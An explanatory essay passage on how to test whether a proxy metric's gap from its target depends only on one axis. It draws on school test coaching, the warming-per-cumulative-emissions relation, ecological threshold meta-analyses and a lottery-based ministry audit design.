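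A shapeless cloud of points can come from noise or from many small missing variables. The ministry can tell which by assessing each school twice with different pupils. If the two results for one school differ as much as results for different schools with the same reading on the axis, the scatter is mostly noise, and larger samples will shrink it. If each school stays well above or below the others in both assessments, the axis is missing something lasting about the schools.

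If the gap forms a loop, so that it is larger when the stakes come down than it was at the same stakes on the way up, then it depends on history. The cause may only be delay, because schools need time to drop a coaching program. To check, the ministry can hold the lower stakes steady for a few years. The gap will drift back to its earlier value if the cause was delay, but will stay where it is if the cause was hysteresis, as in the example of the inspectors who penalise unusual schools.

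### Warming and cumulative emissions

Climate scientists plot the rise in global temperature against all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialization began, an axis that comes close to passing. Two papers set out the relation in 2009. *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* cites modelling experiments in which the total people could emit for a given amount of warming did not depend on when they emitted it. *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon would most likely cause peak warming of 2 °C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C.

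The current best estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, according to the Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. That is about 1.65 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon. People emitted about 2.39 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019, which corresponds to 1.1 °C of warming.

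Herrington and Zickfeld (2014), in *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response*, ran almost exactly the test described above. They gave a climate model 24 emission scenarios in five groups, and all the scenarios in a group had the same total emissions. In the group with the highest total, one scenario released all the remaining carbon almost at once, by 2010, while another spread it out until 2400. Within each group, peak temperature was nearly the same regardless of when the carbon was emitted. The exceptions were two scenarios that emitted more than their group's total and then removed the excess. In those, temperature peaked before the removal.

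The curve was not quite straight. Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon fell from about 1.9–2.0 °C in the group with the lowest total emissions to 1.3–1.5 °C in the group with the highest. The same axis also failed for the greatest weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, because faster emissions weakened it more even when the total was the same.

In *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets*, MacDougall (2017) attributes the agreement between routes to two effects that nearly cancel. When people emit carbon dioxide quickly, the ocean has less time to absorb it, so more stays in the air and traps heat. But the ocean takes up heat more strongly when warming is fast, which holds the surface temperature down. In simulations without the carbon cycle, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause 2 °C of warming varied by 17 per cent between a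 slow and a fast rise in its concentration, compared with only 0.3 per cent when the carbon cycle was included. MacDougall calls the near-match a coincidence unique to carbon dioxide and expects no equivalent for methane or nitrous oxide. His explanation is less well established than the relation itself, because later work with five detailed climate models found that the ocean's uptake of heat and its uptake of carbon change quite differently over time, and that carbon uptake on land matters too.

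A social metric lacks most of what makes this axis work.

| Carbon dioxide and warming | Coaching and the gap in test scores |
|---|---|
| A tonne has the same effect on global temperature whoever emits it | An hour spent on fractions and an hour spent on guessing techniques have different effects |
| The warming from a tonne lasts for decades to centuries | Coaching loses value when the test changes or teachers leave |
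| The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere | The effect depends on which schools coach and who copies them |
| The effects of fast emissions nearly cancel | Nobody has found effects of fast coaching that cancel |

Fading is the easiest of these differences to correct for. Suppose each hour of coaching adds 0.1 points to the gap, and half of the effect disappears each year. Districts that coach for 40 hours in the final year end with a gap of 4 points. Those that coach for 10 hours a year for four years end with 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9 points. Total hours fail the test because both groups coach for 40 hours but end with different gaps. The ministry could instead halve the value of an hour for each year between it and the final year. The second group then has 18.75 effective hours against 40 for the first, and both gaps equal 0.1 points per effective hour.

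Even the climate axis is less certain when people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, because the IPCC notes that there is limited evidence for using the relation then. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, then reduce emissions and finally remove carbon until the total was back to zero. The total was 1,000 billion tonnes in year 100, while it was rising, and again in year 200, while it was falling. In most models, the temperature difference between those two years matched the warming or cooling that continues after emissions stop, so a delayed response to emissions seems to explain much of it.

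### Thresholds in ecosystems

Ecologists have had less success with pressures on ecosystems, such as warming, fishing and fertilizer. In 2020, nine of them looked for thresholds, meaning levels of pressure beyond which an ecosystem responds differently. They collected 4,601 measured effects from earlier studies, in 36 sets, each covering one kind of pressure and response.

To compare the responses, they took the natural logarithm of the ratio of a quantity's value in the disturbed ecosystem to its value in the undisturbed one. If fertilizer halves the quantity, for example, the response is ln 0.5, or −0.69. They analysed most pressures in their original units, such as degrees of warming. To pool all 36 sets, they rescaled each pressure so that its median was 0 and its values ran from −1 to 1.

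They then ran three tests on each set:

- Responses changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 sets, judging by the KL divergence between responses at a given pressure and responses overall.
- The spread of responses changed significantly in 8 sets, but only 3 of these fitted the idea of a new kind of response above a threshold.
- Responses did not form two separate clusters in any set.

In the pooled data, responses became larger and more varied as pressure increased, but the variation grew mainly in the top 3.5 per cent of the pressure range. The ecologists called this a "sledgehammer effect", because a large enough blow transforms any system. They concluded that thresholds are rarely detectable and are a poor basis for environmental policy.

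The common scale is a weak point of the pooled analysis. Readings of 0.5 for warming and for fertilizer share only their position in the range that researchers happened to study. One unusually extreme experiment could pull all the others of its kind towards the middle. A similar scale for coaching hours and citation pressure would have the same defect, because it would rank schools against schools and scientists against scientists without showing which of the two metrics was under more pressure.

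Four other ecologists replied that the method could miss real thresholds. Thresholds differ between ecosystems and can move over time, so pooling many cases blurs them. Researchers have also documented sudden shifts in individual ecosystems. The original team's simulations support this objection. Their tests detected the thresholds they had built into noise-free artificial data, but the tests for spread and for clusters quickly lost that ability as noise increased.

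The original team replied that they had never denied thresholds exist. A study of one ecosystem that finds no threshold is hard to publish, so nobody knows how typical the documented cases are. They also warned that limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas near the top of the range scientists recommend.

Both positions can be right, because thresholds can exist in particular places without showing up in pooled data. *Quantifying Patterns of Change in Marine Ecosystem Response to Multiple Pressures* kept each pressure on its own axis and reported breakpoints, for example where the previous year's fish landings reached 220,000, 400,000 and 770,000 tonnes. Some of these breakpoints may be due to chance, because the method searches for several breaks along many pressures. Keeping pressures separate also doesn't guarantee a clear curve. *Meta-analysis-derived estimates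 of stressor–response associations for riverine organism groups* gathered 1,332 relationships between river life and single pressures such as salinity and temperature, and found them modest and highly variable.

### A design for a school test

A ministry has an advantage over most of these ecologists because it can decide which schools come under which pressure. For example, a ministry with 80 districts of five schools each could make four changes and choose the districts for each by lottery.

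| What the ministry does | What moves | What should hold still |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 20 more districts a year a test-preparation program | Adoption share | Stakes, test, program |
| Publishes school results in half of the districts | Stakes | Adoption, test, program |
| Has the program draft either 10 or 1,000 practice sheets and keep the best | Computing power per lesson | Adoption, stakes, lesson time |
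| Schedules 40 hours of coaching in one year or over four | Timing | Total hours |

The staggered start lets researchers separate the program's effects from those of the calendar year. In any year, districts still waiting for the program have the same economy, weather and test questions as those that already have it. Only waiting districts should serve as the comparison, because the gap in districts that started early may still be growing.

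Other quantities will not stay completely constant. Head teachers whose results become public may add coaching of their own, so hours would rise along with stakes. The ministry therefore has to record what each school did as well as what the lottery assigned to it.

When a lottery is impossible, a rule change that reaches some places or people before others can partly replace it. The Italian promotion rules applied to the whole country at once, so comparing professors who had more to gain with those who had less was especially useful.

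The target needs an independent audit. Unlike the national test in the Texas study, the audit has to give results for individual schools, which means assessing perhaps 30 pupils in each, or 12,000 a year. It should cover the same curriculum with new questions in varied formats. The auditors should not give school results to anyone who judges the schools, because the audit would then become high-stakes and turn into a second proxy. They could also offer a small reward to randomly chosen pupils to see whether the others are trying.

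The next step is to put scores and audit results on one scale. As in *Better Call Reward*, the ministry could define the gap as the rise in score minus α times the rise in the audit result. Here α is the covariance between scores and audit results during a warm-up period, divided by the variance of the audit results. α estimates how many points of score went with each unit of learning before the program began. In the first example, α is 20 points per year of learning, so if the score rises by 20 points and learning rises by four months, the gap is 20 − 20/3, or about 13.3 points.

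An imprecise audit makes α too small and the gap too large. If a quarter of the variance in the audit results is measurement error, α comes out at 15 and the gap at 15 points. The warm-up also sets the zero point, so if schools were already coaching during the warm-up, the formula does not count the gap they started with.

For each school and year, the ministry would have to record:

- the date and the version of the test;
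- every pupil's answers and mark, not just the pass rate;
- which pupils were absent or excluded;
- hours of coaching per pupil and the method used;
- the program's version, the lessons that used it and the number of drafts per practice sheet;
- what the head teacher and the school stood to gain or lose at each score;
- which other schools' methods the head teacher had seen;
- the audit results, with their margin of error.

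These records can be used to measure all the main candidate axes. KL distance, for example, compares the distribution of marks in districts with the program to the distribution in districts still waiting for it.

### Comparing axes by prediction

The ministry can now fit a curve for each axis in some districts and test how well it predicts the gap in others. It should hold back all the schools that followed one route, not just a random selection of schools. Otherwise an axis could do well only because the test schools followed the same route as the schools used to fit the curve.

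Suppose all districts have used the program for three years, and the average gaps, in points, are as follows. The figures are invented.

| | 20 hours of coaching | 40 hours of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Results not published | 1 | 2 |
| Results published | 3 | 6 |

Hours alone fail the route-independence test, because districts with 20 hours can have a gap of either 1 or 3. Stakes alone fail too. The ministry then sets aside the districts with published results and 40 hours, and predicts their gap from the other three groups.

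| Axis | Predicted gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2 | 4 |
| Hours | 2 | 4 |
| Stakes | 3 | 3 |
| Hours and stakes, effects added | 4 | 2 |
| Hours and stakes, effects multiplied | 6 | 0 |

Adding the effects predicts a gap of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, since 20 more hours added 1 point and publication added 2. Multiplying them predicts 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 points, since more hours doubled the gap and publication tripled it. Two axes together can predict the gap when neither can alone, but only if the analyst combines them correctly. With real data, the ministry would hold back each group in turn, because one good prediction could be luck.

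The comparison would also have to be repeated with another test or in another country. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) found that seemingly harmless changes to a language model experiment could completely change the trend.

An axis can also appear to pass because the data are too imprecise to show a difference. Suppose the measured gap varies between schools with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 schools on each route, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.42 points, so the test would probably detect a true difference of 1 point. But if the five schools in each district behave alike, 100 schools count as only 20, and the standard error rises to 0.95 points. The ministry should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and pass an axis only if the data rule out a difference of that size.

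### Several axes or one index

Reporting several axes separately keeps information that is lost when they are combined into one index. If coaching hours hold steady while the program searches a hundred times as many drafts, separate readings show which of them changed and what the ministry could limit, while an index might barely move. An index also gives companies and schools one number to manage, and they would probably shift their effort to whatever it leaves out.

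The argument for an index is that nobody can compare sectors without one. If an education ministry reports coaching hours and a media regulator reports computation per recommendation, neither can tell whose metric is under more pressure. A government that can afford only one audit needs a common measure to decide which metric to audit.

The trouble with an index is that its rankings can depend on how its components are weighted. Suppose schools score 80 out of 100 on stakes and 20 on computing power, while video sites score 30 and 90. With equal weights, video sites rank higher, by 60 to 50. If stakes count for 70 per cent, schools rank higher, by 62 to 48.

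Assessors of European rivers, lakes and coasts use both approaches. *European aquatic ecological assessment methods* distinguishes methods tested against a single pressure, such as phosphorus, from those tested against an index of several pressures. A third group is tested against a shared biological measure that helps align national assessments. This measure compares the state of the water, which different countries can observe in similar ways, so it avoids combining unlike pressures such as phosphorus and acidity into one number.

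A government could take the same approach by comparing audited gaps across sectors, measuring each gap in standard deviations of that sector's target. This would show where metrics have already drifted, though not where pressure is building. To forecast the gap, it could set the index's weights in each sector to predict it. It would have to fix those weights before the next audit, because refitting the index after every audit would always make it seem to have predicted the gap.
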